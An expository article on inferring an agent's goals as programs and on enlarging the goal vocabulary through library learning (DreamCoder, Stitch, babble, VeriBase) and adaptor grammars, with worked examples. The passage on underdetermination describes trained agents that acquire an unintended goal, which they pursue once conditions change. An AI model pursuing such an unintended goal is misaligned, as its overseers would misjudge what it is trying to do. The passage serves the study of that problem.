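# Growing the vocabulary in which an agent's goals are inferred: library learning and expanding grammars

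## Goals written as programs, and the limits of a chosen vocabulary

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from its behavior. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a trained neural network. Psychologists study how people infer one another's goals, and computer scientists build systems that infer goals. The computer science work is often called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a goal and produces behavior.

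One family of methods represents each candidate goal as a short program in a formal language and searches for the program that best explains the agent's behavior. Someone has to choose the language's basic terms, and these methods cannot infer a goal that those terms cannot express. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to add terms to the language from data. Some turn recurring program fragments into named parts, which is called library learning. Others use grammars with no fixed size, learn new terms from raw observations, or ask a language model for vocabulary.

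### From behavior back to a goal

The usual recipe is Bayesian, and Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, gave it its classic form:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}, \text{environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{environment}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment})$$

The last factor is the prior, the plausibility of the goal before the agent has moved. The factor before it is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with this goal would have acted as this one did. To compute a likelihood the observer needs a model of how agents choose. A perfectly rational agent never slips, so under that model a single clumsy step would rule out the true goal. Observers therefore usually assume noisy rationality, in which better actions are more probable and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones:

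$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value, under goal $g$, of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliable the agent is. When $\beta$ is zero, the agent acts at random, and when $\beta$ is high, the agent nearly always takes the best action.

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with a red ball at one end and a blue ball at the other, and each step costs one point. A step the wrong way makes the trip two steps longer. With $\beta = 1$, an agent that wants the red ball steps toward it with probability 0.88, and an agent that wants the blue ball takes the same step with probability 0.12. One step toward the red ball therefore multiplies the odds that the agent wants it by about 7.4, and three steps multiply them by about 400.

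Baker and colleagues compared this kind of calculation with human judgment. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked destinations and rated how likely each one was whenever the animation paused. While the path was still the shortest route to both A and B, they rated the two about equally. Once the dot had passed the obstacle and turned toward one of them, their ratings of A and B diverged, as did the model's probabilities.

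The same study illustrates how an observer whose hypotheses leave out the right explanation can mistake the poor fit for noise, with nothing to indicate that a hypothesis is missing. Its simplest model gives each agent one fixed destination, so it can account for a detour only by lowering $\beta$, which means treating the agent as erratic. A richer model, in which agents can change their minds, explains the same path by a change of goal.

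*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) points out that most computational models had long assumed "a small and fixed set of possible goals". In its experiment, participants watched an agent stack lettered blocks and guessed which English word of three to eight letters it was spelling. The blocks in a scene could spell between 145 and 807 words. The paper's model completes whatever partial word is on the table ("ink" suggests "pink") instead of scoring every possible word, then applies the choice rule to discard completions that the agent's moves make implausible. Its guesses overlapped with people's slightly more than those of exhaustive scoring did (0.33 to 0.36 against 0.31), and the match was closest when the model held only two candidates at a time. This is a good way to find a goal in a large set, but the set is still limited to words in a dictionary.

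*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) drops the list and infers open-ended Python programs from robot demonstrations. The programs take as input a scene graph, a structured record of the objects present, so what they can express still depends on what the graph includes.

### The parts of a goal language

A goal language is a formal language in which each program states a possible goal by scoring a state of the world or a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions over time). For example, an agent might move objects around a room with a marked zone on the floor, where each object is either red or blue and either a ball or a cube. A designer might supply the atoms red(x), blue(x), ball(x), cube(x) and in_zone(x). An atom is a term that no other term in the language defines. Operators such as "and", "not", "for every x" and "at the end" combine atoms into programs. The program "for every x,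 if red(x) and ball(x), then at the end in_zone(x)" gives a score of one to trajectories that finish with all the red balls in the zone and zero to the rest.

The atoms also determine what any such program can respond to. A trajectory's label history is a table of "true" and "false" values, with a row for each moment and a column for each atom applied to each object. A program built only from atoms and operators depends only on this history.

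Since there are infinitely many programs, the prior has to spread its probability over them somehow, and a common choice is to favor short ones. The description length $L(g)$ of a program is the number of bits needed to write it in the given language, and the prior is then

$$P(g) \propto 2^{-L(g)}$$

If the language has sixteen equally probable symbols, each takes four bits. The condition "red" uses one symbol and "red and ball" uses three, or twelve bits, so a goal about red balls starts out 256 times less probable than an otherwise identical goal about red things. Evidence can overcome this penalty for complexity when the behavior clearly distinguishes the two goals. Three steps as informative as those in the corridor, with their factor of 400, would be enough.

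### A language built from invented games

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, took the atoms of their vocabulary from goals that other people had made up. They placed participants in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of balls, blocks, bins and furniture, and asked each one to invent a single-player game with a scoring rule. After exclusions they had 98 games, which they translated by hand from English into programs. Each program has a section of "preferences", which describes what the player should bring about, and a section on scoring. Many also specify how to set up the room or when the game ends.

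Throwing a ball into a bin shows how the operators work. The program matches a moment when the agent holds the ball, then a stretch when the ball is moving and the agent is not holding it, then a moment when the ball is in the bin and no longer moving. The scoring section counts how often this sequence occurs. The language has no term for "throw", so the program expresses it by combining three simpler atoms (holding, moving, being inside) in sequence.

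*Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024), a preprint, describes how its vocabulary was developed. The researchers began with PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems, and departed from it when a game contained something PDDL had no counterpart for. They alternated between translating more games and revising the grammar. As one would expect, some of the resulting predicates are used far more than others. Holding an object comes up 327 times in the 98 games and being in motion 312 times, while crouching comes up twice. One predicate identifies the color of the rug under an object. It is hard to imagine anyone listing that in advance, yet the games use it eleven times. No predicate describes how heavy an object is.

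This language grew to fit goals that its designers had not foreseen, but people added the new terms, working from the players' own descriptions. When a player wrote about the color of the rug, the researchers could see that they needed a term for it. An observer who has only a recording of the play has no such description to show which terms are missing.

Even with the descriptions in hand, Davidson and colleagues left out two games as too complex, one of which referred to the controls of the simulator itself. They also never implemented a few rare predicates in the interpreter, the software that runs a program on recorded play. They expect other domains to require changes to the language's syntax and semantics, and they see no obvious way to write a goal like "I want to do well in school" as a program.

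A language may also be able to express a goal that nobody ever finds. The expressive power of a language is the set of goals that some program in it states, however long the program, while its reach is the set of goals that a search with limited time or program size can find. Davidson and colleagues drew 6,144,000 programs at random from their grammar, using rule frequencies fitted to the human games. Only eleven passed a basic coherence check, which requires, for instance, that a program use every variable it introduces. All 98 human games pass it. An evolutionary search over the same number of candidates, guided by a learned measure of how human-like a program is, filled all 2,000 places in its archive with programs that pass. Both methods used the same grammar, so the expressive power was the same, but the evolutionary search had far greater reach.

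That learned measure also takes the place of a description-length prior. It combines 89 features of a program, with weights chosen to separate the human games from about 100,000 randomly damaged copies. Human raters' scores for the human games and for generated games of the same broad type did not differ significantly, but the raters judged generated games of types no participant had invented to be less human-like. Davidson and colleagues did not add a length penalty, and they leave open whether one would make the generated goals more human-like.

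### Choosing among supplied goals

*Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) addresses inferring goals rather than inventing plausible ones. Participants played a two-dimensional game in which they launched a ball at bins, boxes, conveyor belts and portals. For each of several levels, they made up a goal, assigned points to its parts, and recorded at least six attempts at it. One participant gave ten points for landing the ball in a basket and two for breaking a box. The study collected 394 goals. A language model drafted their translations into programs, and the researchers checked and corrected the drafts. The programs use only three temporal operators: "once" for a condition that holds at some point in the flight, "at-end" for one that holds when everything has settled, and "then" for a sequence.

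A turn in this game is a single shot, with 100 possible strengths and 360 possible angles, which makes it possible to simulate all 36,000 shots and score each of them under each goal. The choice model follows in three steps:

1. Normalize the scores, so that goals with generous point values do not dominate.
2. Blur them slightly across neighboring strengths and angles, so that a near miss earns some credit.
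3. Convert the result into probabilities with the noisy choice rule, using a fitted temperature of 1.243 (temperature plays the part of $1/\beta$).

The likelihood of a goal is the product of the probabilities of the recorded shots. There is no prior over goals, so a long program is not penalized for its length.

For the inference test, the researchers kept the 354 goals that had at least six demonstrations and at least two attempts with a nonzero score. They gave the method the demonstrations for one goal, and it had to identify that goal in a set of two to eight that participants had created for the same level. For each of ten level variants and each set size, they drew 200 sets and tested the method on every goal in each set. Accuracy was well above chance at every set size. With four goals to choose from, it was above chance on all ten variants, though it varied a good deal between them.

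The result is encouraging, but Davidson and colleagues call the method far from perfect. The fit of the choice model gives some idea of how much each shot contributes. On goals held out from fitting, the average negative log probability of a shot was 9.61, compared with 10.49 if probability were spread evenly over 36,000 shots. The model made the shots people took a little more than twice as probable as uniform guessing. People miss, but the model treats every demonstration as an attempt at the best possible score.

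The test's omissions matter more for the problem of vocabulary. The true goal was always among the candidates, written as a program in a language the researchers had adapted to the game. The method did not search the language for a goal, which Davidson and colleagues leave to future work. They also say that their primitives may not match the ones people think in. A forced choice would not reveal this mismatch, because the method would return the best available candidate even if the true goal were missing.

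### When several goals fit

More demonstrations help only where the candidate goals disagree about what the agent should do. Underdetermination means that several goals explain all the observed behavior equally well. In the maze experiment it was brief, ending when the dot turned toward A or B, but in other cases it continues however long the observer watches.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains when the observer knows the agent's whole policy, its probability of taking each action in every state. For agents that follow the noisy choice rule, two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping and redistribution. Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$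 to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $\gamma$ is the agent's discount factor. In effect, the agent gains a bonus on entering a state and loses it on leaving. Redistribution moves reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the expected reward.

This ambiguity does no harm in the environment where the observer watched the agent, because all the remaining reward functions rank policies in the same order there. The guarantee does not carry over to a different environment. If the effects of actions change in even one state, the remaining reward functions can be as far apart as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows. For example, a reward for an outcome that never occurs in the old environment can take any value without affecting behavior there, but that outcome may be common in the new environment.

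A similar gap arises when training covers only some situations. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals when both make the same policies optimal on every training distribution. An agent trained in such an environment to pursue one goal may pursue the other once conditions change.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, produced such agents on purpose. They trained neural networks to reach an object of one color and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. When that is the only object in the maze, "reach red things", "reach crosses" and "reach red crosses" all predict the same behavior. They then tested 108 of the agents in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairings. Shape tended to attract the agents more than color did. The preferences were also fairly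 consistent, since a single score per object correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing. The agents had acquired something much like a goal, but their success in training did not reveal which one. Brown and Young could separate the effects of color and shape because they knew to vary both.

### A goal outside the vocabulary

In the room with the marked zone, suppose each object also has a weight, heavy or light. The designers' atoms still cover only color, shape and in_zone(x). Weight does not affect any label, since a heavy red ball and a light red ball would look the same and the agent would carry both equally fast. In the training rooms, all the red balls are heavy, and the red cubes, blue balls and blue cubes are all light. The agent's goal is to collect heavy objects, so it carries each one into the zone and leaves the rest where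 they are.

An observer using the designers' language will conclude that the agent collects red balls. The shorter hypotheses "red things" and "balls" fail because the agent ignores red cubes and blue balls. "Red balls" fits every training room, and each new one makes the observer more confident in it. In a later room with a light red ball and a heavy blue cube, the observer predicts that the agent will fetch the ball, but the agent fetches the cube.

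Brown and Young's agents posed an easier problem, because color and shape were both in the experimenters' vocabulary and the right pair of objects could distinguish them. Here the true goal is not among the hypotheses, because no program over these atoms can express it (the proof is short). Neither a better search nor a different prior over the same programs would help.

A designer who noticed the failure could add heavy(x) by hand, much as Davidson and colleagues added an atom for the color of the rug. Library learning and related methods are meant to let a system extend its own language. Some systems already do this in one sense. DreamCoder, a program-learning system, finds fragments that recur in the programs it has written and names them. In this room, the obvious fragment to name is "red and ball". Naming it would cut that condition from twelve bits to about four, which would make the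 mistaken goal more probable, and the language still couldn't express weight. Can a goal language grow to express a goal that its designers left out? And when a method adds a term, how can we tell whether the term expresses something new or only renames what the language could already express?

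## Inventing primitives by compressing programs

Much of today's library learning goes back to DreamCoder, which Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) built for programming problems, not for goals. The system starts with a small language and a set of tasks, such as sorting a list of numbers, each specified by a few examples of inputs and correct outputs. It writes programs that solve some of the tasks, looks for parts that these programs share, and adds the shared parts to its language. Each addition is a learned primitive, a named term that the designers did not supply. The learned primitives make up the library, and the programs they come from are the corpus.

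### One cycle of DreamCoder

DreamCoder repeats a cycle of three phases, which Ellis and colleagues named after waking and sleeping. Write $X$ for the set of tasks, $\rho$ for a program, $D$ for the current language (starting terms plus library) and $Q$ for a neural network that guides the search. The three updates are:

$$\rho_x = \arg\max_{\rho} P[\rho \mid x, D], \quad \text{where } P[\rho \mid x, D] \propto P[x \mid \rho]\, P[\rho \mid D] \qquad \text{(wake)}$$

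$$D = \arg\max_{D} \; P[D] \prod_{x \in X} \; \max_{\rho \text{ a refactoring of } \rho_x} P[x \mid \rho]\, P[\rho \mid D] \qquad \text{(abstraction)}$$

$$\text{train } Q(\rho \mid x) \approx P[\rho \mid x, D], \quad \text{with } x \text{ from } X \text{ or from } D \qquad \text{(dreaming)}$$

The wake phase holds the language fixed and searches for the most probable program for each task. For tasks defined by input-output examples, the likelihood $P[x \mid \rho]$ is one if the program gets every example right and zero otherwise. All programs that solve such a task therefore have the same likelihood, and only the prior $P[\rho \mid D]$ distinguishes them. The system tries candidates in the order the network ranks them and keeps the best five solutions for each task.

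The abstraction phase holds the solutions fixed and looks for the language that makes them most probable, with a penalty $P[D]$ on large libraries. The inner maximum allows the system to replace each solution with whichever refactoring (an equivalent program written differently) best suits the new language. DreamCoder adds one routine at a time and stops when no addition raises the score.

The dreaming phase trains the network to predict, from a task's examples, which program will solve it. Ellis and colleagues typically had 100 to 200 tasks per domain, too few to train a large network, so half the training data consists of invented tasks. The system draws a random program from its own language, runs it to produce a task, searches for the best solution, and trains the network on the pair of task and solution. These invented tasks get more useful as the library grows. In a drawing domain,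 most random programs drew simple line segments at first, but after twenty cycles they drew elaborate figures that recombined shapes from the library.

Wong, Ellis and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics*, write out the prior that connects the phases. A program's probability is the product of the probabilities of the terms in it:

$$P[\rho \mid D] = \prod_{t \in \rho} P[t \mid D]$$

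The negative logarithm of this product is a description length. It works like the length prior for goals, except that a frequent term takes fewer bits than a rare one. The library has its own prior, $P[D] \propto \exp(-\lambda \sum_{\rho \in D} \text{size}(\rho))$, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty per unit of definition size. Maximizing the abstraction objective is therefore the same as minimizing the total length of the library and the rewritten solutions, which is why people describe the method as compression.

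### Rewriting programs before comparing them

The refactoring step distinguishes DreamCoder from a search for repeated text. Ellis and colleagues illustrate it with the tasks of doubling every number in a list and subtracting one from every number. The system starts without any command for working through a list, so its solutions write out the recursion in full. If the list is empty, the program returns an empty list. Otherwise, it computes a value from the first element and puts it in front of the program's output for the rest of the list. That value is "first + first" in the doubling program and "first − 1" in the subtracting program.

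Comparing the text of the two programs would reveal their shared skeleton, but could not turn it into a function with a slot for the part that differs. The differing parts, "first + first" and "first − 1", refer to the first element of a list that the skeleton itself takes apart, and that element has no name outside the skeleton. DreamCoder therefore rewrites "first + first" as "apply the function $z \mapsto z + z$ to first", and "first − 1" as "apply the function $z \mapsto z - 1$ to first". This makes both programs longer, but the differing parts are now self-contained functions that a caller can pass in. The skeleton, with a slot for a function, is what programmers call *map*, which applies a given function to every element of a list.

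The difficulty is that each program in this example has about $10^{14}$ refactorings, even with a limit on how many steps may separate a refactoring from the original. DreamCoder stores them in a graph that keeps each shared subprogram only once. The graph has about $10^6$ nodes and takes minutes to build, whereas listing the refactorings one by one would take centuries.

A year later, *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021) defined the permitted rewritings precisely. Two programs count as equivalent if substituting arguments into functions turns one into the other. This rule uses no knowledge of the domain, so it holds in every domain but cannot establish that $2 + 1$ equals $1 + 2$, or that "red and ball" means the same as "ball and red".

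### What a name is worth

The compression objective is easy to work through for goals. In the room with the marked zone, suppose an observer has already written goal programs for twelve agents. Eight programs contain the condition "red and ball", two contain "red and cube", and two contain "blue and cube". Written out in full, the first condition is and(red(x), ball(x)), a tree with five nodes: "and", "red", "ball" and two copies of x. (The earlier count of three symbols left out the variable.)

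Suppose a single node can now stand for the whole condition. That saves four nodes in each of eight programs, or 32 in total. Storing the definition once in the library takes five nodes, so the net saving is 27.

Cao, Kunkel and colleagues (2022), in *babble*, give a general formula that also charges for arguments. For a fragment of $s$ nodes that occurs $n$ times and takes $u$ nodes to call, it comes to

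$$\text{gain} = n\,(s - u) - s$$

If the language requires the caller to pass x to the new name, a call takes two nodes instead of one and the gain drops to $8 \times 3 - 5 = 19$. If a fragment like this one occurs only once, naming it increases the total node count in either case, because the definition adds more nodes than the single call saves.

Adding a name to the language also increases the number of bits needed for each node. A node takes four bits when the language has sixteen symbols, but about 4.09 when the new name makes seventeen. If the twelve programs average 15 nodes, the corpus shrinks from 180 nodes to 153 (definition included), or from 720 bits to about 625. The saving is about 95 bits, compared with 108 if each node still took four bits.

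We can use the same formula to compare the name "red and ball" with more general templates, which could leave the shape open, as in "red and [shape]", or leave both parts open.

| Candidate | Programs it fits | Gain if x needs no passing | Gain if the caller passes x |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red and ball" | 8 | 27 | 19 |
| "red and [shape]" | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| "[color] and [shape]" | 12 | 19 | 7 |

The most general template fits all twelve programs but gains the least, because every call has to specify the color and the shape. If the room had more colors and shapes, and each of the twelve programs used a different pair, the same template would still gain 19, while naming any single pair would produce a net loss.

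Wong and colleagues describe this problem in drawing tasks. Compressing a program for a large hexagon can produce a function that draws polygons with any number of sides but fixes the side length at three. A programmer would probably make the side length an argument too, but that version may compress the solved tasks less well. They therefore also trained on short descriptions, such as "large six gon", on the theory that useful functions tend to correspond to words. When the programs represent goals, the library reflects the mix of goals in the corpus, so an observer who has mostly watched agents collect red balls gets a term for red balls.

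### Depth against breadth

A shorter corpus is useful mainly because short programs are easier to find. Ellis and colleagues estimate search difficulty as roughly breadth raised to the power of depth, where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of terms worth considering at each choice. A new name reduces the depth of programs that use it but adds to the breadth for all programs, including those that never use it.

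This trade is uneven in the goal language. With sixteen symbols, a blind search for a 15-node program has $16^{15}$ possibilities, or about $10^{18}$. If the program contains "red and ball", naming that fragment adds a seventeenth symbol but shortens the program to 11 nodes, which cuts the search to $17^{11}$ possibilities, about 34,000 times fewer. For a 15-node program without the fragment, the search grows to $17^{15}$, about 2.5 times larger. One well-chosen name therefore enlarges the search for other goals relatively little, but these increases multiply as the library fills with names that rarely help.

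DreamCoder's network limits this problem by steering the search away from terms unlikely to help with the task at hand. Palmarini, Lucas and Siddharth (2023) point out in *Bayesian Program Learning by Decompiling Amortized Knowledge* that the network affects the library only indirectly, by influencing which solutions the system finds and then compresses. If a task has several solutions, compression may shorten one that the network would never have steered the search towards.

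Their alternative asks the network directly. For a program $\rho$ that contains a fragment $f$, they measure how much of the difficulty of generating the program would disappear if the fragment came free:

$$C(q, \rho, f) = \frac{n_f \log q(f)}{\log q(\rho)}$$

Here $q$ is the probability the network assigns and $n_f$ is the number of times the fragment occurs. If the network assigned every symbol the same probability, "red and ball" would account for five of the 15 nodes in a goal program and score one third. Palmarini and colleagues found that this approach learned domains faster and generalized better than DreamCoder's own method, especially when few example solutions were available. Because the network also makes predictions about unsolved tasks, the approach can pick out fragments that are rare in existing solutions. Compression alone overlooks these fragments. *Prospective Compression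 in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) takes up this limitation by studying people who build abstractions without knowing what tasks will come next.

### How much the library contributed

In DreamCoder's text-editing experiment, a typical task is to infer from "Alan Turing" → "A.T." that "Grace Hopper" should become "G.H." Ellis and colleagues trained the system on 128 automatically generated tasks and tested it on 108 problems from a 2017 program synthesis competition. With ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% of the test problems before training and 79.6% after, and the average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. With the competition's larger allowance of an hour and eight processors per problem, it solved 84.3%, slightly more than the best competitor's 82.4%. The competition also supplied a hand-made set of primitives for each problem, but DreamCoder instead used the same learned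 library for all of them.

In the list-processing experiment, DreamCoder first learned *filter*, which keeps the elements that meet a condition. It used *filter* to define the maximum of a list, used the maximum to define the $n$th largest element, and then sorted lists by taking the largest element, the second largest, and so on. The sorting program makes five function calls with the library, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. The same program makes 32 calls in the starting language alone, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than $10^{72}$ years.

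The 32-call version uses only the terms the system began with, so every routine in the learned library that sorting relies on is a defined primitive that can be expanded back into those terms. The starting language could already express sorting, and the library made the program easier to find. The same holds for the experiment in which DreamCoder learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data. It began with arithmetic and a few list operations, built dot products and vector norms from them, and then learned a template for inverse-square laws that applied to both gravity and electrostatic force. Each of these impressive discoveries is a combination of arithmetic and list operations, applied to quantities that the researchers had chosen to include in the data.

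The rise from 3.7% to 79.6% can't all be credited to the library, because it compares an untrained system with one that has both a library and a trained network. Ellis and colleagues therefore tested versions without the library, versions without the network, and versions that stored whole solutions for reuse instead of looking for shared parts. The full system solved the most held-out tasks in every domain. Its lead was largest in drawing and in building towers from blocks, where it solved nearly all the held-out tasks and no alternative passed 60%.

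The library's and the network's contributions to these results can't be separated, because each component improves the other. A better network solves more tasks, which gives the abstraction phase a larger corpus, and a better library gives the network more realistic invented tasks to train on. Systems with the network ended up with deeper libraries, meaning more layers of routines that call other routines. Library depth also correlated with the proportion of tasks solved ($r = 0.79$), but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because each data point is one training cycle and much else improves from cycle to cycle. Comparing systems at equal depth is more informative. Those with the network solved more tasks than those without it, so the network's guidance is useful even with a good library.

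### Faster searches for shared parts

DreamCoder's refactoring takes a lot of computation, which limited it to small collections of short programs. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2023) introduced Stitch, which skips most of the rewriting and builds each candidate primitive directly, from the top of the program tree down.

Stitch starts with a blank, which fits every part of every program, and fills in one piece at a time. In the corpus of twelve goals, "[blank] and [blank]" fits twelve places, "red(x) and [blank]" fits ten, and "red(x) and ball(x)" fits eight. Filling in a blank can't increase the number of places a fragment fits, and a fragment can't save more nodes than those places contain, so Stitch can set an upper limit on the savings from any completion of an unfinished candidate. For example, "blue(x) and [blank]" fits two places of five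 nodes each, so no completion of it can save more than ten. Once Stitch has found a candidate that gains 27 (or 19, if the caller passes x), it can discard that whole branch. The search finds the best single primitive under its scoring rule. Stitch then rewrites the corpus with that primitive and searches again.

On collections of programs from DreamCoder's experiments, Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder and used about a hundredth of the memory. Its compression matched or beat DreamCoder's in four of five domains. In the fifth, list processing, it usually did better but sometimes did worse, because plain Stitch cannot do the rewriting that exposes functions like *map*. A prototype that applied one step of DreamCoder's rewriting before running Stitch's search recovered *map* and four similar functions in about 51 minutes, while DreamCoder took more than two and a half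 days.

Stitch also handled much larger collections. Bowers and colleagues took eight sets of 250 drawing and building programs, learned up to ten primitives from 80% of each set, and measured compression on the rest. Programs for houses shrank by a factor of 8.9 in both the training and test portions, and programs for castles by about 2.6 in both. DreamCoder found no primitives in any of these sets, even with hours of running time and 256 gigabytes of memory. The similar compression on training and test programs suggests that the primitives did not merely fit the training sample. But both portions came from the same source, whose creators had deliberately given the programs layers of shared structure.

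Cao and colleagues built babble to address the other weakness, that the same thing can be written in different ways. Suppose that of the eight programs about red balls, five say "red and ball" and three say "ball and red". A method that compares only the text finds two fragments. Naming both saves 15 nodes for the first and 7 for the second, 22 in total, but leaves the language with two names for one condition. A method that treats the two orders as equivalent needs only one name and saves 27.

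A user gives babble a list of such equations for the domain. The system then works in stages:

1. It applies the equations to build a graph that holds all the equivalent versions of the corpus together.
2. It compares pairs of subprograms in the graph, keeping what they share and putting a blank wherever they differ.
3. It selects the set of resulting templates that makes the whole corpus smallest, using an approximate search.

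An example from the babble paper shows that a text-based method can be sensitive to how programs are written. Three drawing programs, totaling 208 nodes, included pointless instructions to scale a figure by a factor of one. A text-based learner found a function for scaled polygons and compressed the corpus to 72 nodes. Removing the pointless instructions shortened the original corpus to 196 nodes, but the compressed version grew to 81 because some polygons no longer had a scaling step to match. Given the rule that scaling by one changes nothing, babble got back to 72.

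Cao and colleagues report that babble compressed DreamCoder's collections better than DreamCoder did and ran 10 to 100 times faster, though it is still slower than Stitch. On a set of gadget drawings, it reduced the programs by a factor of 5.25 without equations and 7.09 with them. Equations helped less on furniture, raising the factor from 4.07 to 4.56. Someone who knows the domain has to write the equations, 7 to 17 for each set of drawings.

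Bowers and colleagues scored Stitch on compression, and Cao and colleagues did the same for babble. Neither group tested whether the resulting libraries led to more solved tasks. Compression is a reasonable measure because shorter programs are usually easier to find, but the polygon example shows that the most compact library may not be the most useful.

### Libraries that language models write

By 2026 the field still turned solved tasks into reusable parts, as DreamCoder had, but created them differently. *VeriBase* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to build a library for software verification. In each task, an agent writes a program and then proves that it meets a formal specification. The proof checker Lean accepts or rejects the result.

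The agents then generalize their own solutions. One task was to sort whole numbers by their last digit. An agent separated the step that inserts a number into a sorted list, then replaced "last digit" with an argument, so that the new function can sort any kind of item by any criterion. The agent also generalized the theorems about the function. Lean checked that the original solution still worked with the criterion set back to "last digit". Finally, agents compare each candidate with the library and add it, skip it or merge it with something similar.

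Compression would probably not have produced this function from one solution, since extracting a fragment that occurs only once doesn't shorten the code. The agent can use a programmer's sense of what is likely to be useful later, which is roughly what Wong and colleagues wanted to get from descriptions of the tasks. Lean guarantees only that the generalization is correct. Zhang and colleagues measured whether such generalizations help. They built a general library from 4,191 programs outside their test benchmarks. Across three benchmarks and three language models, it raised the average success rate from 63.0% to 73.0%. Adding libraries built from tasks similar to those in each benchmark raised it to 78.5%.

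On a benchmark drawn from complete software projects, they also replaced the supporting theorems that people had written with their own library. With one of the three models, the success rate was 81.0%, against 84.0% with the human-written theorems. Tasks of this kind were far beyond DreamCoder, which worked with short programs in small languages. But both systems add a part to the library only after it has been used in a solution that a machine has confirmed.

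### What goals would need

None of these systems infers what an agent wants. To use one for that purpose, a researcher would need a corpus of goal programs. A compression method could run on Davidson and colleagues' bedroom games or on the ball-launching goals without changes to either collection, but those programs began as goals that people had stated. An observer who has only behavior must first infer the programs, and any incorrect ones will enter the corpus too.

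The makeup of the corpus matters too. Ellis and colleagues advise in their 2021 paper that tasks should range from easy to hard and that the same abstractions should be useful throughout. They warn against combining easy list problems with hard graph problems, because what the system learns from the first won't help with the second. A corpus of goals might easily lack such shared abstractions. For example, a term for "thrown into a bin" helps describe many ball games but little else a child might want to do in a bedroom.

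The harder requirement is a substitute for the solved task. In the wake phase, $P[x \mid \rho]$ comes from running a program and comparing its output with the right answer. For goals, the natural substitute is the likelihood from the noisy choice rule, which takes much more computation. In one of DreamCoder's baseline comparisons, plain enumeration tested up to 400 million programs for a single task. In the ball-launching game, testing one goal means scoring 36,000 possible shots, so the same search would require about 14 trillion scores. The result is also a matter of degree, because a clumsy attempt at one goal can look like a competent attempt at another, whereas a sorting program either returns the sorted list or doesn't.

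An observer could still check an inferred goal by using it to predict what the agent will do in a new room, and reject it if it predicts badly. This would catch many errors if the new rooms differ from the old ones in the right respect. But "red balls" would pass in every room like the heavy-object collector's training rooms. If eight of the twelve agents shared that collector's goal, the wake phase would return "red balls" for all eight, and the abstraction phase would then name "red and ball" because of its gain of 27 nodes.

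Ellis and colleagues add the condition that the starting language should be able, at least in principle, to express a solution to every training problem. In programming, the person who sets the tasks can usually ensure this, but the observer in the room cannot, because the wrong goal has passed every test, leaving no unsolved task to suggest that a term is missing.

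## Grammars and feature sets with no fixed size

A nonparametric Bayesian grammar reuses fragments without the separate step that DreamCoder and its successors have for deciding which ones to name. Each time the model generates a program, it may copy a piece it generated before, and every copy makes further copies more likely. "Nonparametric" means that the designers do not fix the number of reusable pieces in advance. Researchers first used the approach to model human language and later applied related methods to programs and reward functions.

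### Copying whole subtrees

The starting point is a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules with a probability attached to each. For the room with the marked zone, a small grammar for conditions on objects could look like this:

- Condition → Color (0.25), Shape (0.25), or "Color and Shape" (0.5)
- Color → "red" (0.5) or "blue" (0.5)
- Shape → "ball" (0.5) or "cube" (0.5)

The model generates a condition by starting from the symbol Condition and applying rules until only atoms remain. The choices form a tree, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of the rules used. "Red and ball" takes three choices and has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Each choice is independent of everything the model has generated before, so after seven conditions of "red and ball", the probability that the next condition is also "red and ball" is still 0.125.

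Johnson, Griffiths and Goldwater (2006), in *Adaptor Grammars*, relaxed this independence by giving selected symbols a cache, a stored list of the complete subtrees that the symbol has already produced. When the model needs another condition, it either copies a whole subtree from the cache or builds a fresh one with the rules. In the version they studied, the Pitman-Yor process sets the probabilities:

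$$P(\text{reuse item } k) = \frac{n_k - a}{n + b}, \qquad P(\text{fresh draw}) = \frac{b + aK}{n + b}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of times the model has used item $k$, $n$ is the total number of uses, and $K$ is the number of items in the cache. The designer chooses $a$, between 0 and 1, and $b$, which is zero or more.

Suppose the model has written ten conditions: "red and ball" seven times, "red and cube" twice and "blue and cube" once. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the probabilities for the eleventh are:

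| Next step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Copy "red and ball" | 6.5/11 ≈ 0.59 |
| Copy "red and cube" | 1.5/11 ≈ 0.14 |
| Copy "blue and cube" | 0.5/11 ≈ 0.05 |
| Draw afresh from the base grammar | 2.5/11 ≈ 0.23 |

A fresh draw can also produce "red and ball", so the total probability of that condition is 6.5/11 + (2.5/11 × 0.125), or about 0.62, up from 0.125 before the cache filled up. "Blue and ball" is not in the cache and can come only from a fresh draw, so its probability has fallen from 0.125 to about 0.028.

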